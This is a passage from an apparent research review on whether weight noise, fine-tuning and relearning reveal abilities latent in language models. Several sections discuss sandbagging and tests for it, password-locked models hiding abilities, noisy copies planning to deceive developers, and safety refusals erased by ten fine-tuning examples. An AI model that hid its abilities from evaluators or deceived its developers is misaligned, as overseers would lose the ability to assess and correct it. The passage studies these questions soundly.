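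This one weight does a general job that the model depends on to use the fact that winter is cold, and nobody would conclude that it stored the fact itself. Restoring the enormous activation while leaving the weight at zero raised average accuracy to about 50 per cent, so a good part of the failure came from losing a single signal. Supporters of the fragility view see this as a clear case of a dramatic change in behaviour that gives almost no evidence about what the model knows.

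Not every model seems to have a super weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super-weight positions in five models, and each model collapsed. In five others, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they zeroed the largest weights and found no measurable effect. This doesn't prove that those five lack super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations and showed that most of the largest weights hardly matter.

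Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several of these models. All of them had activation spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when he removed the weights responsible. Wesel suggests that most of these models spread influence too widely for any one weight to become indispensable, and that Qwen3-MoE may be an exception because its training let the experts specialise more. He did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs.

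Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only the weights that seem to matter most, the largest ones, in a one-billion-parameter model called OLMo-1B. They froze the rest and trained on four-option science questions. Accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64 per cent. The weights where a model breaks most easily may therefore be poor ones to train, and finding them does not show where the model's knowledge is stored.

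But the same experiments show that gibberish is poor evidence of lost knowledge. After the deletion, OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,024, while its accuracy on the science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Wesel found something similar in Qwen3-MoE. Its text was nonsense, but when he compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU, it still chose the right one more often than a guesser would. (He generated the nonsense at a temperature of 2.0, because at ordinary settings the damaged model often ended its message at once, so the sampling may account for some of the disorder.)

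*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of a weight matrix, which recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance. The patch restored the output by a different, more distributed route instead of relearning the original weight. A patch that small could hardly contain a language model's knowledge, so most of that knowledge must have survived the deletion. This is informal work on one small model, but it fits the benchmark results. The fragility view is right that a damaged model's text reveals little about what the model holds, but this also means the text doesn't prove that an ability has gone.

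### Longer training can make a model easier to damage

How easily a model breaks also depends on its training history. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to their weights. For a fixed amount of noise, the damage to the models' predictions grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Up to a certain point, the gains from longer pretraining outweighed the extra damage. Beyond that point, a model with more training was worse after the noise than one with less.

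Their theory gives a reason, using a network that consists of two square matrices multiplied together. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But noise with standard deviation γ now has something new to damage, which costs 2mγ²s on average, where m is the width of the matrices. The net gain is

s² − 2mγ²s = s(s − 2mγ²),

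which turns negative once the remaining features are weaker than 2mγ². Longer training adds ever weaker features, and each gives the noise one more thing to disturb.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect in a larger model. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored about 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They did not see this in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect may set in later in larger models, or not at all.

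Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend in a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, whose basin widened as pretraining went on. The two results may come from different stretches of training. Chen and colleagues trained their model on roughly 160 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues trained the 30-million-parameter model behind their main results on about 133 tokens per parameter at the shortest budget and over 4,000 at the longest. A basin could widen early and narrow later, though neither team followed one model through both phases. The two teams also scaled their noise differently. Springer and colleagues matched it to the spread of the weights at the start of training.

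Differences in training complicate any test that compares a suspect model with an ordinary one. If the two respond differently to the same noise, one of them may have hidden behaviour, or one may just have had more training. The comparison is informative only if the two models have similar training histories.

### The same function written in different weights

A more basic problem with measuring how far a model can move before it breaks is that two models with identical behaviour can get different results. Suppose a network computes f = w₁ · w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f = 1. If we add 0.1 to each weight, the first network gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the second gives 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02. If we instead add independent random noise with a small standard deviation σ to each weight, the output varies by about σ√(w₁² + w₂²), which is 1.4σ for the first network and 10σ for the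 second. The second therefore seems about seven times as fragile as the first, even though the unperturbed networks do the same thing.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that this happens in real network designs. They studied networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Depending on the number chosen, this can make the loss around the weights as steep as one likes. Dinh and colleagues were responding to the claim that networks work better on new data when the loss around their weights is flat. They concluded that flatness means little until someone specifies how the weights encode the function.

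The same trick works on current language models. Their feed-forward units usually multiply two sets of numbers together, and one of these sets is proportional to the weights that produce it. Doubling those weights and halving the weights applied to the product leaves every answer unchanged. In principle, then, one could rescale Qwen2.5-7B's weights so that it gave the same text as before for every prompt but collapsed at a far smaller σ.

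*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) modifies existing definitions of flatness so that rewriting the weights in an equivalent form no longer affects the result. Most noise experiments on language models use the same σ for every weight, so such rewriting can still affect their results. This matters a good deal when comparing models from different developers, but less when two models come from the same training recipe, since nobody has rescaled their layers arbitrarily.

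Ordinary training choices can also make a model much less fragile while barely changing how well it predicts text. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of their GPT-2 model normally and another with fresh noise in its weights at every step. The two predicted text almost equally well, with losses of 3.05 and 3.11. At a noise scale of 0.035, the first model's loss rose to 7.41 and the second's to only 3.52.

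### The order in which abilities fail

Critics of the fragility view can reply that models don't break arbitrarily, and that if abilities fail in a repeatable order and at different distances, perturbation has revealed a kind of structure. Chen and colleagues found that different random directions gave nearly identical curves, and that some abilities failed sooner than others. In Llama and Qwen, coding had a narrower basin than the other abilities. In Mistral, safety had a much narrower basin than basic ability. Easier tests tended to have wider basins than harder ones. In three models that also accept images, reading text in a picture was the most robust skill, while reasoning about images and refusing harmful requests failed earlier.

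Abilities may fail in this order partly because the tests require answers of different lengths. Suppose noise gives a model a 0.5 per cent chance of a fatal error at each token, whatever the task. It will complete a 20-token answer without one about 90 per cent of the time, but a 300-token program only 22 per cent of the time. Coding would fail first even if the network stored coding and general knowledge in the same way.

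The length of the answers can't easily explain why safety is fragile in Mistral but not in Llama or Qwen, because the test was the same for all three models. That difference must come from the models, and is the best evidence for the reply. But it could reflect how the weights encode each ability. If safety depends on one layer more than coding does, rescaling that layer could make safety fail first under perturbation without changing any of the unperturbed model's answers.

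The reply succeeds against the claim that perturbation reveals nothing but damage. An evaluator could learn from perturbation that one model's refusals would probably survive further training less well than another's. But this concerns behaviour the unperturbed model already shows. Latent structure, in the sense at issue, does not appear in the unperturbed model's behaviour, and the order in which visible abilities fail can't establish that hidden ones exist.

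Part of the suppression reading is the expectation that the newest training will break first, and the order of failure is evidence on that point. Safety training comes late in a model's development. In Mistral the safety basin is narrow, which fits the expectation, but in Llama and Qwen it is as wide as the basin for basic ability. Late training can evidently be either fragile or robust, so suppression that came from fine-tuning might outlast the ability it hides.

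The fragility view has difficulty explaining why models sometimes improve under perturbation. Damage can't explain Mistral Large's perfect score under noise. A basin with a flat floor wouldn't allow such a gain, unless some of the few directions that Chen and colleagues' test could not rule out improve the model.

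## The view that many behaviours lie close to a large model's weights

Gan and Isola attribute the improvements that noise sometimes brings to what surrounds a large model after pretraining: many nearby weight settings that specialise in different tasks, which they call a thicket. On this explanation, noise moves the model to one of these settings rather than uncovering something that training had hidden. Around a small or untrained model, good settings are so rare that random noise almost never reaches one.

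### Counting the neighbours that do better

Gan and Isola added noise with σ = 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the solution density δ(m), the chance that a noisy copy beats the original by at least m. Among 500 noisy copies of each model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0 per cent in the smallest model to 64 per cent in the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 per cent.

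These figures are less striking than they look, because about half of the copies would match or beat the original even if noise only changed which borderline questions a model got right. Larger models also withstand noise of a given σ better, so some of the rise from 0 per cent must come from copies that are merely undamaged. The densities for positive margins are better evidence, because a lack of damage would not explain why a copy beat the original by five points. These densities also rose steadily with model size.

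To find out whether the better copies were better at everything, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They summarised the result as the spectral discordance,

D = 1 − (1 / M(M−1)) Σ C_jk, summed over j ≠ k,

where M is the number of tasks and C_jk is the correlation between the copies' ranks on tasks j and k. If the same copies lead on every task, D is 0. If a copy's rank on one task tells us nothing about its rank on another, D is 1. Values above 1, up to 7/6 for seven tasks, mean that doing well on one task tends to go with doing badly on others. D rose with model size, and Gan and Isola concluded that the neighbours of large models are specialists.

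At least part of this rise may have a simpler explanation. Noise that seriously damages a small model probably hurts some copies more than others on every task, so their ranks agree across tasks and D stays low. If noise hardly affects a large model, its copies' scores may differ mainly by chance, and their ranks on one task would be largely unrelated to their ranks on another. D would then be close to 1 even without any specialists, because ranks ignore the size of the differences.

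The better test is whether copies that do well on some questions also do well on new ones. Gan and Isola checked this with a procedure called RandOpt. They made 5,000 copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scored each on 200 training questions, and had the best 50 vote on the answer to each test question. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K from 79.8 to 87.1 per cent. Voting among 50 answers from the unperturbed model reached 82.5 per cent, so voting explains only part of the gain. In a smaller model, the single best copy also scored substantially higher than the original, though it gained less than the group of 50. Because the test questions weren't used to choose the copies, luck in the selection can't account for these gains.

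RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with equal training compute. On Countdown, it raised the instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B's score from 64.8 to 85.0 per cent, while two standard methods reached about 69 per cent. Much of that lead came from voting, because the same two methods reached about 79 per cent with voting. RandOpt did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, and its scores stayed near zero on untrained models of every size. What the selected copies can do therefore depends on pretraining.

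### A thicket in one dimension

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a network small enough to show what the noise does. The network reads a stretch of a curve and predicts the next value, then uses its own predictions to continue the curve. They gave 1,000 noisy copies the beginning of a straight line to continue, after three kinds of pretraining.

Without pretraining, small amounts of noise hardly changed the prediction, and larger amounts changed it without producing a good continuation. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines, steps and other shapes, the noisy copies continued the curve in many ways, all resembling shapes from the training data, and the best few followed the line. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network already predicted the line almost perfectly, so noise could hardly improve it. Gan and Isola call this last case a plateau.

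In the mixed case, the network had learned to continue lines but couldn't reliably recognise one from a short stretch. Noise pushed some copies towards treating the stretch as a line. The noise didn't create the ability to draw lines, and nothing had been suppressing it. Pretraining can therefore have supplied the ability under both the reachability and suppression readings, but under the reachability reading no separate mechanism was keeping it from showing.

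### Why random search can work in billions of dimensions

Random noise can find a useful change among billions of weights, even though almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the useful one. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) explain why in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*. Suppose a small weight change δ improves the score by a·δ, where a is the gradient of the score. If the model has D weights and each receives random noise with standard deviation σ, then δ has a length of about σ√D, and the cosine of its angle with a is typically about 1/√D. The two factors of √D cancel, so the improvement from one random copy has a standard deviation of σ‖a‖, however many weights the model has.

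The best of N copies then has an expected gain of about

σ‖a‖ √(2 log N).

The last factor is about 2.8 for 50 copies and 4.1 for 5,000, so using a hundred times as many copies increases the gain by only about half. If another task improves along a direction b at right angles to a, choosing copies for the first task moves them no further along b than chance would. This predicts that the chosen copies will be excellent at the first task and no better or worse than other noisy copies at the rest, which gives a discordance of about 1.

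The theorem assumes that the effect of noise is roughly linear. To test where this holds, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared Qwen2.5-0.5B with noise added to its weights and with the same noise subtracted. Switching from adding to subtracting reverses a linear effect but not an effect of curvature. The linear part dominated at σ of about 0.0001, and at larger values random changes mostly made the model worse. At the smaller scale, a vote among selected copies gained about 10 points on a set of yes-or-no questions but nothing useful on a set of easy science questions.

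RandOpt uses noise 10 to 30 times larger than this, and the density measurements use noise 50 times larger. The linear range may be wider in bigger models, but Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko report it only for this small model. Their theorem shows that the number of weights is not an obstacle in itself, but it doesn't yet explain Gan and Isola's results. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also got weaker results with larger models. In five of eight tests on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the best noisy copy they kept showed no gain on fresh questions.

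They also found that random noise can miss an improvement that is known to be close. They trained a small transformer until it lost the ability to sort digits, then briefly retrained it until the ability came back. Random noise added to the model before this retraining raised its sorting accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Noise restricted to the directions of roughly the first ten retraining steps raised it by 9 points. The useful directions also changed as the weights moved. The main directions at the start had an overlap of only 0.12 to 0.17 with those 100 steps later, where 1 means full overlap. Which behaviours lie near a model therefore depends on exactly where its weights are.

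### Improvement without sandbagging

Tice and colleagues' sandbagging test is based on the premise that noise should almost never substantially improve a model already showing its true ability. The gains from RandOpt conflict with that premise. A weaker version of the test could still work if sandbagging models improve more than ordinary models with similar training, or improve under a larger share of random draws. But an evaluator would then need to know how much ordinary models improve, which seems to depend on model size and the task.

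Gan and Isola considered whether their models could have been sandbagging. Their main evidence against this is OLMo-3-7B. RandOpt raised the base version's score from 31.3 to 59.3 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 78.5 to 85.0 per cent on GSM8K. Because the model's training data and methods are public, they could rule out deliberate sandbagging.

This is a good argument against deliberate suppression, but a base model can fall short of its ability for other reasons. It has learned to continue text, including text that contains bad mathematics. Adding noise to its weights might make it less likely to imitate a poor solution without teaching it anything. It is unclear whether such a model was "already showing its true ability", and the premise is hard to test without deciding that.

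The other two arguments are weaker. One is that people usually associate sandbagging with larger models, while noise also improved a model with half a billion parameters. But developers can train a small model to hide an ability, as the password-lock experiments showed. Gan and Isola also overstate the half-billion-parameter model's gain in their discussion, which gives its GSM8K score after RandOpt as 61.2 per cent. Their results table attributes that figure to a different search method and gives 54.1 per cent for RandOpt, which is still well above the original 39.9. The other argument is that if a model only sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, a vote among its own answers should recover its ability, yet RandOpt usually did better than such a vote. This is evidence against occasional sandbagging, but not against a model consistently choosing the same wrong answer, because that answer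 would win the vote.

### Better answers or better formatting

The noise may instead fix the way a model presents its answers. The GSM8K prompt requires the final answer to follow a particular marker, and a strict checker rejects a correct number anywhere else. Gan and Isola tested this in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, using 3,000 noisy copies and a vote among the best 50. The selected copies scored 86.7 per cent. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. The copies got wrong only 0.7 per cent of the problems the original had answered correctly.

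Roughly three-fifths of the gain came from formatting. These 19 points don't really contradict the premise about honest models, because a model that solves a problem but puts the answer in the wrong place isn't showing its true ability. The other 12.3 points do challenge the premise, but they are less secure than they appear. The split implies that the original model scored only about 56 per cent (86.7 − 19.0 − 12.3 + 0.7 = 56.1). The main results give the same model 79.8 per cent, which suggests more lenient marking. On that marking, the whole gain from RandOpt was 7.3 points, and voting without any noise accounted for 2.7 of them.

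The answers themselves probably still improve, but the gain seems closer to five points than to twelve. Gan and Isola separated formatting gains from better answers for one model on one test, and formatting could account for more or less of the gain in the OLMo base model. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions about where to put an answer, so the model that most clearly isn't sandbagging may also have the most formatting to fix. Dufour and colleagues reported that random changes to the logits alone succeeded, which also fits the idea that many of these gains are shallow.

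Shallow gains still support the view that many behaviours lie close to a large model's weights. Gan and Isola expect thickets of formats, personalities and areas of knowledge as well as of reasoning methods, since a test score depends on all of these. But shallow gains make it harder to infer from an improved score that noise has revealed a hidden ability to reason.

### One push for every prompt

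Gröger, Wen and Brbić also think that the abilities were there before the change, but they start from fine-tuning instead of noise. Their method separates what an update does to every prompt from what it does to particular prompts. LoRA adds a small trained matrix ΔW to each weight matrix. If z is the activation entering that matrix for some prompt, and μ is the average of z over many prompts, then the update adds

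ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ).

Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA updates on 18 models and split each update's effect into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies from prompt to prompt. They then ran each model with only one of the two parts. On 17 tasks that test knowledge and reasoning, the shared part alone kept 85 per cent of the gain from training. They take this as support for their view that fine-tuning mostly gets a model to use what it already has. They call this actualisation, after Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and using it.

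The shared part is enough for most of the gain, but it often isn't necessary. Without it, the models kept 61, 75 or 84 per cent of the gain, depending on how it was removed, so the shared part and the rest must overlap a good deal in what they can do. LoRA also moved different prompts in similar directions, but this is weak evidence for actualisation. The average cosine between the change for a single prompt and the shared direction was 0.91, and an untrained LoRA with random weights reached 0.84. The case for actualisation rests on how well the shared part performs.

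Gröger and colleagues found that the shared part kept 74 per cent of the gain on the letter cipher and the lookup table, which no base model could have known, compared with 92 per cent on simple instructions such as copying the input. On the lookup table alone it kept 64 per cent. They expected a difference in this direction, but it is too small to be a test by itself.

### Actualised or memorised

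Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a different test. They count a capacity as actualised if a constant push learned from some inputs also works on inputs outside that training set. If the push helps only on the training items, the model has memorised them.

They trained the vector on only 8 examples and tested it on new ones. For traits such as answering in French or talking like a pirate, it achieved 59 per cent of the gain from training on 80 examples. For simple operations on the input, it achieved 68 per cent. The lookup table assigned each first letter of the input to an unrelated word. After training on 8 letters, the model correctly answered 28 per cent of new prompts beginning with those letters and 0.1 per cent of the rest. So the same kind of vector generalised on the traits and operations but stored individual entries from the lookup table.

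The test depends on what counts as a new input. In another experiment, the rule took the first letter of a list of made-up words and mapped it to one of three answers using an arbitrary table. The push reached perfect accuracy on lists whose words had never appeared in training. If any new list counts as a new input, this would count as actualisation, even though the table could only have come from the training examples. The model could presumably already identify the first letter. The test separates that existing ability from what training added only if the experimenter holds back some of the letters as well as some of the lists.

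Before training in that experiment, Gröger and colleagues also fitted a simple classifier to the base model's activations for each of six rules in four models. In all 24 combinations, the push learned a rule only if the classifier could already recover it. For example, neither method could count vowels modulo three, while a large LoRA update reached about 55 per cent in one model and 52 in another, compared with 33 for guessing. This is good evidence that a constant push relies on information already present in the activations. However, the vectors for these rules were trained on up to 10,000 examples, so the model may still have had to learn how to use that information.

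### Why noise finds some behaviours and misses others

Gröger and colleagues propose that a noisy copy becomes an expert when it happens to land in a region where the base model uses an ability it already has. Noise should then reach behaviours with wide regions and miss those with narrow ones. They measured the width by rotating each trained push and scaling it up and down. A push typically kept at least half of its gain when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its trained size, or when rotated by up to about 50 degrees.

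They then made 300 noisy copies of each model, kept the 20 best and tested those on new examples. For 12 of the 18 models, some of the chosen copies still beat the original on GSM8K. For nine other behaviours, none of the model and behaviour pairs in the narrowest quarter of regions had an expert, compared with 17 per cent in the widest quarter. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions had no experts in any model.

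These results support a link with width, but random noise often failed to find experts. Even among the widest regions, the search found none in about five cases out of six, and ten of the 18 models had no experts on any of the nine behaviours. Finding a thicket of better maths solvers around a model therefore doesn't mean that a few hundred random draws will find every behaviour the model could learn easily.

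Width also cannot explain the successes quite as directly as Gröger and colleagues suggest. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, while 50 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.64, so a random shift would essentially never land in such a region. But a copy counts as an expert if it improves somewhat, and a small movement towards the region may be enough for that. The trained push also tended to produce behaviours with wide regions most strongly, so width may partly measure how easily the model can produce a behaviour.

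Gröger and colleagues mapped the regions for ten behaviours at several stages of OLMo-2-7B's training. The typical region covered 17% of the area they examined at the end of the main pretraining stage, 40% in the finished base model and about 80% after the model had learned to follow instructions. If fine-tuning mainly covered up what a base model could do, as the suppression reading holds, one might expect these regions to shrink. The behaviours were harmless, such as languages and answer formats, so safety training might still shrink the regions for behaviour that developers want to prevent.

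### Does a model have the behaviours that lie near it?

Suppose that one noisy copy in 500 writes a workable plan to deceive its developers, and the original model never does. One view is that the original still has this behaviour as a disposition. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it off, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, a model might have a behaviour that it would show only after a small change to its weights. This is close to Gröger and colleagues' use of potentiality, and it suits some practical purposes. For example, a developer who is about to publish a model's weights should care about any behaviour that a user could bring out with one easy change.

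A critic can object that the comparison with glass is misleading, because knocking a glass over tests the glass as it is, whereas adding noise to the weights produces a slightly different model. We wouldn't normally call a locked door open because someone could remove the lock. A defender can reply that people also change a little with every experience, and we wouldn't say a pianist who needs an hour's practice has lost the ability to play. That seems right for small changes, but it makes having a behaviour a matter of degree, so anyone who claims that a model has a behaviour has to specify how large a change is needed to produce it.

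A more serious problem is that contrary behaviours may be equally near. Another copy in 500 might be more scrupulous than the original and admit mistakes that the original would hide. If a model has every disposition that lies near its weights, then it has both of these, and knowing that doesn't help us predict which one it will show.

When two opposite behaviours lie equally close to a model's weights, that isn't much of a problem for claims about its abilities. Aristotle pointed out that a doctor's knowledge can be used to cause illness as well as to cure it, and a model can likewise be able to write both an honest report and a deceptive one. But the equal closeness matters a great deal for claims about the model's tendencies, because those are claims about which of the two it will do.

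Finding a behaviour close to a model's weights is much better evidence of a complex ability than of a bad intention, partly because of how much information the search itself adds. Choosing the best of 5,000 randomly perturbed copies adds only about 12 bits, far too few to specify how to solve word problems, so a copy that solves them must have got most of its skill from training. But a single bit is enough to choose between honesty and deceit. If an evaluator reads 500 outputs and reports the most alarming one, the bad intention it shows may come from the evaluator's selection, even though the competence to carry it out came from the model.

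To argue that a model tends towards a behaviour, one would have to show that noise in its weights shifts it towards that behaviour more often than away from it. If the same noise made 40 of 500 copies more deceptive and only 2 more honest, that would suggest a tendency towards deception, especially if a model with similar training showed no such imbalance. The comparison would have to test perturbed copies of both models, because two models with the same outputs can behave differently after a single update.

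## Whether recovered behaviour was stored all along: evidence from forgetting and relearning

A small change to a model's weights can produce a behaviour that the model may never have learned. Forgetting is easier to interpret, because researchers know that the model once had the ability. When new training makes a model fail a test that it used to pass, the training may have erased the ability, or the ability may still be in the weights without showing in the model's answers. The suppression reading depends on abilities often surviving in this way.

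### Sudden forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a network learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single-digit numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it soon lost the sums it had already learned. A network can learn both kinds of sum if its training alternates between them, so lack of capacity did not cause the loss. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly likewise argued that networks find the structure in a set of items if training on each item is gradual and interleaved with training on the others.

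French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, attributed catastrophic forgetting to overlap. A network spreads each item over many connections and uses the same connections for many items, so changing them to learn a new item disturbs the old ones. This explains why the network gets old items wrong, but it doesn't show whether the network still stores anything about them.

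### One hundred facts

One way to test whether a model still stores lost material is to retrain it on that material and measure how quickly it learns. Fast relearning is weak evidence of storage because the retraining examples contain the answers, so the model may be learning them afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also point out that there is no reliable baseline for how many training steps relearning should take if the information is gone.

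A better test is to retrain the model on part of the lost material and see how it does on the rest. Suppose an experimenter invents 100 people, gives each a home town picked at random from a list of 20, and trains a model until it has learned them. Training the model on something else then cuts its score to 10 out of 100. The experimenter retrains it on 50 of the people until it gets all 50 right, then asks about the other 50.

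Those 50 people don't appear in the retraining examples, so a model that had lost their towns would have to guess and would get two or three right. If it gets 40 right, the towns must have been in its weights before the retraining. Naming one town out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Allowing for the mistakes, 40 right answers out of 50 correspond to nearly 140 bits, far more than an experimenter could add by picking the best of several thousand noisy copies.

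The experimenter also needs a control, which could be an otherwise identical model that never learned about any of these people and is trained on the same 50 facts. If the control also does well on the other 50, the training must have taught it some pattern in the data, such as surnames that go with particular towns. If the control gets 3 right and the first model gets 40, the first model has recovered (40 − 3)/(50 − 3), or 79 per cent, of what there was to recover.

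A failure is harder to interpret. If the first model also gets only 3 right, it may no longer store the towns, or the retraining may not have removed whatever was keeping them out of its answers.

### Why practising some items restores others

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described this kind of recovery in 1986, in a network they had damaged. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, then studied it in a network that had learned something new. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to link 100 random input patterns to 100 random outputs, then trained it on 5 new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much as on the retrained pairs. This happened even when they retrained it on only 10.

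Their explanation is geometric. Imagine a network with two weights and one output. To give the right output y for an input (x₁, x₂), its weights must satisfy

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = y,

which is a straight line on a graph of w₁ against w₂. A network that knows two such associations sits where their lines cross. Random noise of a given size moves it to some point on a circle around the crossing. A little retraining on one association then moves the weights straight towards that association's line, and from most points on the circle this also brings them closer to the other line. The exception is when the lines are at right angles, in which case practising one association does nothing for the other.

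Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a network with no hidden units, random inputs made of zeros and ones, and random noise added to every weight. Practising one item improves another by a quarter as much as practising it directly would. These small effects add up. At the start of retraining on 50 items out of 100, each unpractised item should improve by

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

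times as much as a practised one. With 10 practised items, the same formula gives 0.77. The effect between any two items is much weaker in a large network if its inputs average zero, because random inputs are then nearly at right angles.

The amount of noise makes no difference to the ratio in this calculation. Even noise that swamped the original weights would leave it at 0.94. Some of the improvement must therefore come from retraining cancelling an error that affected all the items alike, which could also help a network that had never learned them. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) separates recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. Recovery occurred without generalisation in networks with hidden units, but not in networks without them. Hinton and Plaut's simulation is therefore better evidence of storage than their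 formula. The 1998 study also found that the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their old values.

*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) gives the same explanation for why recovery happens: each association is spread over all the connection weights, so relearning some associations restores others.

### Losing the answers in 150 steps

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the relearning test on a language model. They trained the model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

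In the first 150 steps of this last stage, the model's accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. After the team retrained it on half of those questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. When they retrained the model from the end of the last stage instead, its accuracy on the other half was still 96 per cent. These figures probably understate the recovery, because the team scored only the first token of each answer before retraining, but the whole answer afterwards.

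Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. The model still had the facts it had learned over 80,000 steps of pretraining, but had lost the more recent skill of using them to answer questions. The team found that the first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in much the same space as the original question training had, and concluded that these steps mostly undid that training.

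This supports the idea that the newest training breaks first, but not the idea that random noise would break it. At the start of the last stage, the gradient for the new questions pointed opposite to the gradient for the old ones. The new training therefore moved the weights directly against the old skill, whereas random noise hardly moves them along any one direction.

The team's safety experiment had a more dramatic result, but it is easier to explain without assuming that the behaviour was stored. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, and its rate of resisting harmful requests fell from 100 per cent to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99 per cent. The requests in those refusals did not come from the original safety data, so the result looks like recovery of items that were not retrained. However, refusing is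 a single policy that applies to every harmful request, and ten examples might be enough to teach it. A model that refused everything would also score 100 per cent. A useful control would be to train the base model, which never had safety training, on the same ten refusals.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a series of eight tasks. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero, then rose again while it was training on other tasks. Those later tasks weren't meant to teach the earlier one, so the recovery suggests that the ability had survived. However, the team warn that real datasets can share knowledge.

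*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that the disruption often affects only the first few tokens of an answer, and that retraining the output layers alone can repair it. If so, the seemingly lost knowledge must still be reaching those layers, because the retraining doesn't change the earlier ones.

Changing the prompt can provide cleaner evidence than any retraining because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the new wording gives no hint of the answer, the answer must have come from the weights. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported in 2023 that translating a prompt into another language could restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. They suggested that fine-tuning had changed which task the model inferred from the prompt. Deeb and Roger note that other researchers recovered information about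 Harry Potter from a model that had supposedly unlearned it, in one case by changing only the format of the questions.

### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

In these experiments, retraining or a new prompt brought the lost behaviour back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it. They call this elasticity. If this effect is real, the base model's behaviour is still in the weights and the model also tends to revert to it.

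Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. The model is first pretrained and then aligned, meaning fine-tuned to behave as its developers want. They prove that if the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's compression of the alignment data k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more.

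The proof has a serious gap as an account of forgetting because it ignores the order of training. It assumes a model trained on the pretraining, alignment and new data together. Yet catastrophic forgetting depends on order, and networks trained on the same material in alternation largely avoid it. Real models are also trained on their alignment data last, which might give that data more influence than its size alone would.

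In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate the answers of later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama-2-7B on a set of general instructions) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 on a test of truthfulness). But the two directions used different answers as training data, and those of the earlier versions may just have been easier to predict.

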